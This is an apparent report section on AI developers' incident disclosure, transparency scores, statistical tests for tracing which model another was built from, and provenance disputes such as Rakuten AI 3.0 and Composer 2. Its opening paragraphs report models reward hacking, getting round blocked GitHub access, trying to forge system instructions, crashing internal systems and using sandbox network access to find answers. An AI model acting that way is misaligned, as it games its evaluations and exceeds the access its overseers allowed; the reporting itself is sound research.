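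Colville also describes a public ledger that Z.ai kept of security flaws its GLM-5.3 model had found. Z.ai said that the ledger listed only flaws that were already public, but later removed it from its website, where it now says that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules also govern how companies disclose such flaws. Colville concludes that the government can stop disclosures even when a developer wants to make them. He does not cite an order to Z.ai, which may have acted out of caution. The ledger recorded flaws that the model had found, so its removal does not show that Z.ai was hiding accidents of its own.

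Technical papers are one of the few other places where Chinese developers describe what went wrong. Most of the episodes Colville collected from papers published in 2026 involve reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, such as by looking up the answers. DeepSeek was the most forthcoming, reporting that its model found other routes to GitHub, a code-sharing website, despite blocked access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai reported that their agents had used the network access in a sandbox, a closed testing environment, to look for answers outside it.

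Other developers disclosed less. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, but not that the model might leave a sandbox to look for answers. In August the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to certain websites, and the model immediately accessed GitHub. Moonshot may not have seen this in its own tests, but the case shows that readers can't assume a model lacks a behaviour just because its developer's paper doesn't mention it. MiniMax was candid about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots but did not say whether its models had tried to leave a sandbox.

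Alibaba published test results that were unflattering to its own model. In late September, its researchers compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure how often the attempts succeeded.

None of the papers reports that a model escaped from a properly configured sandbox or caused a security incident in someone else's systems. Colville knows of no outside tester who has found such a case. Chinese models may never have done this, or companies may have reported it only to the authorities. He advises against relying on technical papers to report incidents, since developers choose what goes into them.

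### How fair are the comparisons?

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that wrote their own reports averaged about twice the score of the others, mainly because they could disclose things that no outsider would have found. Only 30% of the companies that Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers name five Chinese companies among those they contacted (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Baidu and 01.AI), and none of them wrote one.

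It is therefore fairer to compare Alibaba and DeepSeek with the four American and European companies whose reports the researchers also had to write. Those four (Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 23, and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. Six companies are too few to show that Chinese developers are more open, and Midjourney makes image generators rather than language models, but the Chinese disadvantage in the overall scores disappears in this comparison. A company's refusal to take part may also reflect a general reluctance to disclose. On six items that anyone could check without the company's help, such as open weights and terms of use, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

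Language could also lower the Chinese scores. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that English searches on Google may have missed Chinese documents, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching. For Alibaba, the AI agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on 16 items, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on another 16. The team used both sets of findings, but because each search missed so much, both may well have missed something else. The team also concedes that some items may be based on American or Western arrangements. A Chinese company may, for example, work with its government through channels that the items on government oversight do not cover.

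IBM's score of 95 shows how much effort can improve a company's result. The team gave companies a sample answer for each item, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format. The answers still contain information that other companies withhold, such as IBM's estimate that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build.

A missing test result does not show that a company skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. Western companies more often say that they are withholding something. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 items. Google acknowledged a lack of disclosure on 30, and argued that details of its training data could help people poison the data and that figures on computing power could expose trade secrets. These answers don't give customers the information, but they show that the company chose to withhold it. Silence from Alibaba could mean that it made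 the same choice or that it never did the work.

Western companies have also become less open. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford University (2025). OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers changed all but nine of the items between the two editions, so a lower score does not always mean that a company withdrew information. Mistral's flagship also went from an open-weight model in 2024 to a closed one in 2025. But IBM and Writer improved under the new items, and the lack of a technical report from Meta is a real loss of information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits are one reason companies keep their training data secret, and this applies especially to American companies, several of which are being sued.

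### Developers in other countries

AI21 Labs is the only company in the index from outside the United States, China and Europe. It earned 11 of the 12 points for disclosing how it acquired its data, far more than Google or Meta. But it scored zero on the size and make-up of the data, although it had disclosed a size of 1.2 trillion tokens the year before. Its overall score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so a company's disclosure habits can change a great deal within two years.

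Wan and colleagues compare American companies with all others because they had too few Chinese companies for a separate group. The four non-American companies (AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) score from 18 to 66, and the American ones from 14 to 95. With ranges this wide, the country where a company is based is a poor guide to how much it discloses.

Neither the transparency index nor the Future of Life Institute's ratings include a developer from South Korea, Japan, India or the Gulf states. Someone choosing a Korean model over a Chinese one because they expect fuller disclosure would have to compare the two developers' model cards and reports themselves.

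## How can outsiders test whether one model was built from another?

Checksums cannot link even a lightly fine-tuned model to its original, because changing a single weight changes the checksum. Outsiders can instead compare the two models' weights, their answers, or the designs recorded in their files.

### Matching designs

Comparing two models' configuration files, tokenizers and tensor names takes minutes. Tensors are the blocks of numbers that hold a model's weights, and each has a name that gives its place in the network, such as the attention weights of layer 3. If the configurations, tokenizers and tensor names all match, someone has probably reused a design, but that is weak evidence of copied weights. Unrelated models often share all three, and tensor names usually come from shared software. Open LLaMA, for example, has the same architecture and tokenizer as Meta's Llama 2, but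 its developers trained it from scratch. Cisco, an American networking and security company, uses this pair in its written rules on model descent as an example of models that look related but aren't.

Unrelated models often share an architecture. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gathered 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Only 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related, so inferring copied weights from the matching architecture would have been wrong for the other 141.

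A model can have a different design from the one whose weights it started from. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means removing parts of it. The smaller model has 28 layers instead of 32, and each layer is narrower, so the two configuration files differ.

### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which each combine the layer's inputs differently and pass on a result. Their order doesn't affect the output, so if someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the model gives exactly the same answers.

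The order of a model's units is still useful evidence. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts from random weights, so chance determines which unit ends up in which position. Two separately trained models therefore have their units in unrelated orders, even if both learned from the same text. Fine-tuning changes each unit only slightly and leaves it in place, so a derivative keeps its base model's order.

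Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test on this. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that the two models started from independently drawn random weights. The test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position, for example by adding up the distances between corresponding layers.
2. Put the hidden units of one model in a random order and measure the similarity again.
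3. Repeat this until there are *T* shuffled copies.
4. Count the copies, *k*, that are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled original was. The p-value is (1 + *k*) / (*T* + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the original order is as random as any of the shuffled ones, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *T* + 1 versions. A p-value of 0.05 or less occurs about 5% of the time in that case. If one model descends from the other, the original order should rank above every shuffled one.

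Suppose a tester makes 99 shuffled copies. If 25 of them match at least as well as the original, the p-value is 26/100, or 0.26, and the tester has no reason to suspect a relationship. If none match that well, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, which is the lowest value 99 shuffles can give, however closely related the models are. To reach a p-value of one in a million, the tester would need 999,999 shuffles, each followed by a new comparison of billions of weights.

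Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster method. For each layer, software pairs every hidden unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, using each unit once. If the models are related, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to that pattern:

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of hidden units and *d* is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. If five units pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and *r* is 0.9. If the pairing is jumbled, such as 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, they add up to 26 and *r* is −0.3. A standard formula converts *r* into a p-value, and the researchers combine the p-values from all the layers.

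The table shows some of their results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Model compared with Llama 2 | Actual relationship | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from pairing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta's earlier model) | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Open LLaMA | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Derivative | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Derivative | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
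| Llemma | Derivative | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

For the three derivatives, the p-values in the last column are too small for the software to store. The faster method separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. Llemma is the most impressive case because it had 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2's, more than a third of what Meta used to train Llama 2 itself.

### The leaked Miqu-70B model

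Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, with those of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version and again got a p-value too small for the computer to store. Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, which have the same architecture, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539, as expected of independent models.

The researchers say this confirms that Miqu descends from Llama 2. The p-value alone only rules out independent origins. It would be just as small if Llama 2 descended from Miqu or if both came from some earlier model, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish these cases. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from Llama 2 would also test as related, although neither company used the other's work. To establish who copied whom, an investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates. For Miqu, the alternatives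 are hard to believe because Meta had published Llama 2 and described its training.

### How far to trust the weight test

A false accusation could do harm, so the researchers checked whether very similar training could make independent models look related. They trained two models with Ai2's OLMo architecture on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then ran four tests at each of four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05 (0.027), which is about what chance would produce.

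The p-values are exact only if the training method treated all hidden units alike. Common methods do, although a few, such as switching off random units during training, need a more general version of the argument. Only one of the two models has to meet this condition, so a developer who knows how it trained its own model can test a suspect model without trusting that model's publisher.

A dishonest publisher can still make the test miss a real relationship, because some changes to the weights have no effect on a model's answers and could disguise a copy without making it worse. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this situation. It pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, using a different measurement of what each unit does each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. Rearranging the model should change both pairings in the same way, so they would still agree.

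This second test has no mathematical guarantee, but it worked well in the experiments. Its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the 141 independent pairs, as genuine p-values would be, and were close to zero on every related pair. It also detected that Vicuna 1.5 was related to Llama 2 after the researchers replaced a block of Vicuna's weights with one trained from scratch. They did this for each of the 32 layers, one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would still work if someone replaced many layers at once.

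The same method can find partial copies. When Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of Llama 3.1-8B with every layer of Llama 3.2-3B, they identified the layers that Meta had kept and found that the 8,192 remaining units in the first layer came from throughout the original 14,336. Meta had disclosed the pruning, but the same comparison would work on a model whose publisher had not disclosed it.

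### Comparing only the answers

If a company offers a model only through an online service, outsiders have no weights to compare. They can send the same prompts to that model and a suspected parent and count how often the answers agree, but the raw count is hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one common measure, Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its ancestor Llama 2 than the predictions of two unrelated models did.

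In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare how often a suspect model agrees with its possible parent to how often it agrees with models that are not its parent. They send random, unfinished pieces of text to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of control models, which are models of a similar type that the suspect does not descend from. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would give the same answer. The agreement between two models, μ, is the share of prompts for which they choose the same next token.

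The suspect must agree with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. For each control, the researchers run a z-test, a standard test for comparing two proportions:

*z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*m*(1 − *m*) / *T*)

Here μ is the agreement with the possible parent, μᵢ the agreement with control *i*, *m* the average of the two, and *T* the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with a control on 35%. Then *z* is 0.05/0.0125, or 4, and a *z* at least that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. With only 300 prompts, the same percentages give a *z* of about 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant.

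Each added control creates another chance for a fluke, so the researchers correct for multiple testing with the Holm–Bonferroni method. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and apply a threshold to each. With 10 controls and an overall error rate of 5%, the smallest must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They declare the model a derivative only if every p-value meets its threshold.

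The method was tested on two collections of popular Hugging Face models, over 600 in total, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the models it declared to be derivatives really were (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real derivatives (recall).

More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. In the collection of smaller models, 500 prompts gave 95% precision and 56% recall, while 2,000 gave 92% and 77%. More prompts also expose small similarities that have other causes, such as two developers training on the same public text. The correction for multiple testing doesn't filter these out, because they are real and it only protects against chance.

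In 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other, the true parent was the model whose outputs matched the suspect model's most often. In the remaining cases, another model's outputs matched more often, so this method would not have identified the parent however many prompts it used.

The choice of controls strongly affects the test's accuracy. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the collection of larger, general-purpose models and below 10% for the more varied one. If the suspect writes computer code and none of the controls does, any other coding model will look like its parent. A control that descends from the same parent without the tester knowing causes the opposite error, because it raises the expected level of agreement and hides the real relationship.

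### Why a good test can produce mostly false alarms

How much to trust a positive result also depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested. Suppose a company wants to know whether any models on a list were built from ones it isn't allowed to use. It has 1,000 pairs to check, of which 10 are a parent and its derivative. Its test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs.

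On average, the test flags 8.5 of the 10 derivatives and 9.9 of the 990 unrelated pairs. Only 8.5 of the 18.4 flagged pairs are real, so precision is about 46%. If half of the 1,000 pairs had been derivatives, the same test would have flagged 425 of them and only 5 unrelated pairs, a precision of 99%. In general, if *s* is the share of derivatives among the pairs, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged:

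precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

Published precision figures therefore don't carry over to a search through thousands of mostly unrelated models. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, a much higher proportion than in the company's list of pairs. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.1% would raise the company's precision to about 90%. The company could also run the quick test on all 1,000 pairs and then compare the weights of the 18 or so it flags. Comparing weights would remove most of the false alarms but wouldn't recover the derivatives the quick test had missed.

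Checking one model against many possible parents also raises the chance of a false match. With 150 candidates and a 1% rate of false flags, a model trained from scratch would be linked to 1.5 of them on average. If the errors were independent, it would have about a 78% chance of at least one false match.

### Testing many candidates together

The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this build-up of errors by testing all the candidates at once. It also allows for more than one ancestor. If a developer fine-tunes model A to make B, and someone else fine-tunes B to make C, then A and B are both ancestors of C. The method produces a "provenance set", a short list meant to contain every true ancestor among the candidates with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

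In one method, researchers give the target model and all the candidates the same prompts and record how much each candidate's answers differ from the target's. They then test the null hypothesis that all the candidates are equally distant from the target. Software shuffles the distances among the candidates for every prompt, which removes any consistent closeness, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the closest candidate is closer than would be likely under the shuffling, the researchers add it to the "provenance set" of models judged related to the target and test the remaining candidates again. They stop when no remaining candidate is significantly closer than the others.

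The researchers tested the method on 455 Hugging Face models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the provenance set included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. In a separate comparison, older methods that check one candidate at a time returned more false ancestors as the number of candidates grew, while the provenance sets stayed close to the right size.

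The method needs a lot of data. Qiu and colleagues normally used 100,000 prompts per model, and the results levelled off at between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors. Short prompts with one-token answers take little compute on a small model, but the test could be expensive on a large model if a company charges for access.

The 95% guarantee only limits the chance of missing an ancestor, so an unrelated model can still get into the set. It is proved for the limit as the number of prompts grows indefinitely, and it can only help if the ancestors' answers remain measurably closer to the target's than other candidates' answers do. The null hypothesis is also somewhat artificial, since unrelated models are rarely all equally distant from a target. This seems to have done little harm in the experiments, where the average p-value was above 0.85 when none of the candidates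 was an ancestor.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a developer accused of copying could use a high p-value as evidence in its defence. A court should be careful with this evidence, because it would show that the accused model isn't unusually close to any candidate the testers included, but wouldn't rule out copying from a model they left out.

### Cisco's toolkit

In spring 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, free software that anyone can use to compare two models or check one model against a database. At its launch, the database covered about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. The kit compares configuration files first. If these don't settle the question, it compares five features of the weights:

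- how the embeddings relate to one another (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token)
- how large the embeddings are
- the small layers that keep numbers within a workable range
- the overall size of the weights from layer to layer
- the weights in corresponding layers.

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* combines several comparisons of two models into a score. According to its documentation, a score above 0.75 is a high-confidence match and a score of 0.65 or less is no match. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves that comparison out of the verdict.

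Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it got 4 wrong. The errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into 4 layers half as wide. The kit correctly identified Open LLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated. The error rate of about 4% is probably optimistic, because Cisco had also used a set of 111 pairs, apparently the same ones, to decide how much each feature should count.

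The kit's treatment of matching configurations is a more serious weakness. According to Cisco's announcement, a configuration file cannot show whether weights are copied. But the kit's documentation says that if two configurations match closely enough, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" and bases the score on them alone. By that rule, Zhu and colleagues' two independent OLMo models would count as a confirmed match, since they have the same architecture. Users should check the separate score for the weights before they accuse anyone of copying. The documentation describes the results as strong evidence but "not absolute proof".

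### What counts as being built from another model?

Two people can agree on all the facts about a pair of models and still disagree about whether one is a derivative of the other. Cisco has published a definition, the Model Provenance Constitution, under which two models are related only if a chain of derivation connects their trained weights. A chain can be made up of any of these links:

- training that starts from another model's trained weights
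- distillation from a teacher model
- a mechanical change, such as quantisation, pruning or merging
- an exact copy.

Under the definition, two models aren't related just because they have similar architectures, tokenizers, training data or test scores, or belong to the same family. Llama 2's 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions, for example, count as unrelated because Meta trained each from scratch.

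Cisco's rules and the test by Zhu and colleagues conflict in two cases, so what it means for two models to be "related" depends on which definition a writer uses. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher because its weights started from their own random values, while Cisco treats the two as related. If two developers train separate models from the same random starting weights, Cisco considers the models unrelated, but they do not meet Zhu and colleagues' condition for independence.

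Cisco's definition also includes distillation, which its own software may miss. The kit looks for similar weights, and a student model that started from random weights need not have weights similar to its teacher's. The definition counts formal distillation but currently excludes training on another model's synthetic data. Outsiders can find these very hard to tell apart, because in both cases the student learns from text that another model wrote.

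To call two models related, Cisco requires official documentation that names the parent and the method, a direct check of the weights, or a peer-reviewed or widely cited analysis by a third party. It treats doubtful pairs as unrelated, reasoning that a false accusation has immediate consequences, while other checks may still catch a missed relationship. That makes sense for a company enforcing a licence, but a security team looking for every model that might have inherited a backdoor would want to treat doubtful pairs as related.

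### Nemotron and Qwen

In August 2026 Cisco and VAIL, a company that identifies models by their behaviour, tested whether a model's origin can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed it. Their paper, *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), studied Nemotron, a family of models published by the American chipmaker Nvidia. According to Nvidia's documentation, some Nemotron models were built from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from Nvidia's own base models, so the researchers could check their results against the documented origins.

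Cisco used the weight-comparison part of its kit on a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL ran 1,159 models on fixed inputs and computed a fingerprint of each from its outputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found its nearest neighbours (the 15 most similar models in the catalogue for Cisco, and 100 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models. If Nemotron models had no connection with Qwen, the share of Qwen models among their neighbours should be about the same as in the whole catalogue.

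| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco: average (range) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

With both methods, the Nemotron models built on Qwen had the most Qwen neighbours and those built on Llama had the fewest. Qwen-based models had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected in Cisco's catalogue and 1.89 times as many in VAIL's. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had no such excess.

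To check whether the order of the three groups could be a coincidence, the researchers randomly reassigned the Nemotron models to the groups 100,000 times. They calculated the p-value as in the shuffling test for weights. It was 0.00001 for Cisco's data, the lowest possible with that many shuffles, and 0.00002 for VAIL's.

This is good evidence that traces of Qwen persist in the group as a whole, but a poor way to classify a single model. In Cisco's data, the share of Qwen neighbours ranges from 7% to 33% both for Qwen-based models and for models built on Nvidia's own weights, so a Nemotron model with 20% could belong to either group. Some of the Qwen-based models are also variants of one another, so they are not fully independent evidence, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge.

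For the models built on Nvidia's own weights, Cisco's comparison of weights found about as many Qwen neighbours as chance would give, but VAIL's comparison of behaviour found more. Nvidia has said it uses Qwen models to write some of its synthetic training data, which might make Nemotron behave like Qwen without sharing any weights. The researchers suggest this kind of explanation but cannot rule out others, such as differences between the two catalogues. They also say their study doesn't show whether any Nemotron model is unsafe, or whether Alibaba has any control over one.

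### Where the tests stop working

All of these tests need something to compare the suspect model with. A weight test needs the possible parent's weights, so it can't check for a closed parent unless those weights have leaked. Many developers also leave earlier versions of their models unreleased. An outsider could check whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next shares weights with a published Qwen model, but not whether it started from one that Alibaba never released. If the kit finds no match in Cisco's database, the parent may be missing from the database.

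Comparing two models' weights won't reliably detect distillation, because a student model need not share any weights with its teacher. Comparing their answers might show a resemblance, but it couldn't show whether the student learned from the teacher's outputs or both learned from the same text. Investigators need evidence about the training data to distinguish these cases.

Researchers know least about how well these tests work when a publisher deliberately disguises a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's publisher is not trying to evade the test, and they leave the opposite case to future work. They expect heavy retraining to hide a model's origin but to cost almost as much as building a new model. Zhu and colleagues' second test withstands several cheaper tricks, but they acknowledge that nobody can list every way to change the weights while keeping the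 model's answers the same. A match in the weights is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one, especially if the publisher had a reason to hide the model's origin.

Most of the evidence also comes from small models. The largest models had 4 billion parameters in Nikolić and colleagues' experiments and 3 billion in Qiu and colleagues', while Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. Zhu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, but only three pairs at that size. The weight test should still work on much larger models, because a tester can compare them one layer at a time. But the error rates of the tests that compare answers might change, since larger models may agree with one another more often.

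## What has come to light when claims of origin were checked?

In March 2026, users traced two prominent models to Chinese base models by reading names that the developers had left in place, without needing to test the models' weights or answers. The accusations against Huawei in 2025 and the South Korean company Upstage in January 2026 relied on measurements and were much weaker.

### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

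The Japanese online retailer Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) called it "Japan's largest high-performance AI model" and gave its size as about 700 billion parameters. Part of the training money came from GENIAC, a programme through which Japan's economy ministry and its technology agency NEDO support domestic AI development.

The English announcement said that Rakuten developed the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and adding its own bilingual data, engineering and research. The Japanese version was more explicit, saying that Rakuten had started from a model available in the open-source community, according to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026). Rakuten therefore didn't claim to have trained the model from scratch, but neither version named the base model.

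Within a day of Rakuten AI 3.0's release, users had opened its configuration file. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, in *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), quotes two of the entries, the model type "deepseek_v3" and the architecture "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM". The model has 61 layers, each 7,168 numbers wide, as in DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's model card (2026) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek gives the same figures for V3.

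The matching configuration alone could mean that Rakuten borrowed only the design. The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab did this with its Inkling model. Inkling's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek V3, but the company didn't use a Chinese base model, according to Xinhua's *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (2026). There is stronger evidence that Rakuten reused existing weights, because it had already said that it started from an existing open model, and few open models are that large. The configuration doesn't show which DeepSeek model Rakuten used, since DeepSeek built R1 and later versions of V3 to the same dimensions. Comparing the weights could show which is closest.

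The licence provided more evidence. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires anyone redistributing the software to keep the copyright notice. Rakuten published its model under Apache 2.0 without that notice. After users complained, it added a NOTICE file with the line "Copyright (c) 2023 DeepSeek", according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, which relays a report by the Chinese news site Guancha. This is the closest Rakuten came to an admission. KOCPC accuses Rakuten of deleting DeepSeek's licence file, while World Journal says only that Rakuten had left it out.

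Some Japanese users had suspected that the model was Chinese in origin because of its answers. When asked about the islands that Japan calls Senkaku and China calls Diaoyu, it gave Japan's position but also mentioned China's claim. When asked about the war, it listed the crimes of Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare unit. These answers were poor evidence of a Chinese origin, since a model trained on ordinary encyclopaedias could give them too. The users were right, but the configuration file was much better evidence.

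Neither report found any public response from Rakuten, and the model card still didn't mention DeepSeek in July 2026. But rakuten-junliu, who uploaded a compressed copy called *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, describes the model as having "DeepSeek-V3 architecture". The account name suggests a Rakuten employee, but nothing on the page confirms it.

There is little practical doubt that the model is derived from DeepSeek's, but it is unclear why Rakuten left out the name. In 2024 the company had said on its website that it trained its 7-billion-parameter models on top of Mistral-7B. It may have wanted to keep a Chinese name out of a project that taxpayers had helped fund. KOCPC treats the omission as a deliberate attempt to hide DeepSeek's role, but its evidence is the omission and the missing licence.

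### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Composer 2 is a programming model from Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor. Its base turned out to be Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot. Outsiders could not compare the two models' weights because Cursor hasn't released those of Composer 2.

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own model. On CursorBench, Cursor's own test, it scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The launch post credited "our first continued pretraining run", as the commentary *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* points out. Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the broad, large-scale training it began with, so the phrase implied a starting model, but readers could easily have assumed it was one of Cursor's own. The launch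 charts also left out Kimi K2.5, the actual starting model, so readers couldn't see how much Cursor's training had improved it.

Users found a model name in Cursor's programming interface that pointed to Kimi and posted it on X. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, one user asked the company to confirm or deny the connection. The user also quoted a clause in Kimi K2.5's licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display Kimi's name.

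The name in the interface could have been out of date or referred to something else, but Cursor soon confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models. This weakens the suspicion that Cursor had broken the licence, although outsiders can't check the terms of the partnership.

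Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from its Kimi base, The Decoder reported. That share doesn't change the model's lineage, because its weights started from Kimi's. Zhu and colleagues' test linked Llemma to Llama 2 despite Llemma's long further training. The share is still useful to customers because the more training Cursor did, the less they can infer about Composer 2's behaviour from Kimi's.

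Cursor's technical report was clearer than the launch post. Xinhua says the report names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes continued pretraining, mostly on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor's own training used 85% of the total computing power, according to the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026). This dispute has the clearest outcome of those covered here because both companies confirmed the lineage.

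### Pangu Pro and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. On 4 July an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that the model had an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang (2025) reported on the Chinese business site TMTPost that the correlation was 0.927 and that the anonymous author said only that they were a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

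Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that its design included important innovations, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

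HonestAGI's fingerprint was much cruder than the test by Zhu and colleagues, which compares weights position by position. For each layer, HonestAGI calculated only the standard deviation of the attention weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average. It then checked whether these values followed a similar pattern from the first layer to the last in both models.

Two unrelated models can easily follow similar patterns. Suppose the spread in five successive layers is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 in another. The correlation is 0.98, although the models share only a spread that grows with depth. Developers who use similar starting values and training methods might well produce the same trend. A correlation of 0.927 therefore means little unless one knows how high the correlation gets between models known to be independent, particularly those with the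 same number of layers.

The difference in size doesn't clear Huawei either. A developer can enlarge a model by copying parts of each layer into several experts and then training them further, so a 72-billion-parameter model could descend from one with 14 billion.

The other clue was a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's code. Huawei said in a statement that the model had drawn on other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. But the code that loads and runs a model is separate from the weights, so reusing the code doesn't show that Huawei copied the weights. The Apache licence also requires anyone who redistributes source code to keep its copyright notices, so an honest user of the code would leave the line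 in. Critics had faulted Rakuten for leaving out such a notice.

The dispute remains open. Huawei's denial rests on its own word, and HonestAGI's method was too weak to refute it. Much of the news coverage came from outlets with a stake in the outcome or little access to the evidence. The South China Morning Post disclosed in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* that Alibaba owns the newspaper. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone with the hardware could compare them position by position to learn more. Huawei could also publish training logs or early checkpoints.

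### Solar Open and South Korea's national programme

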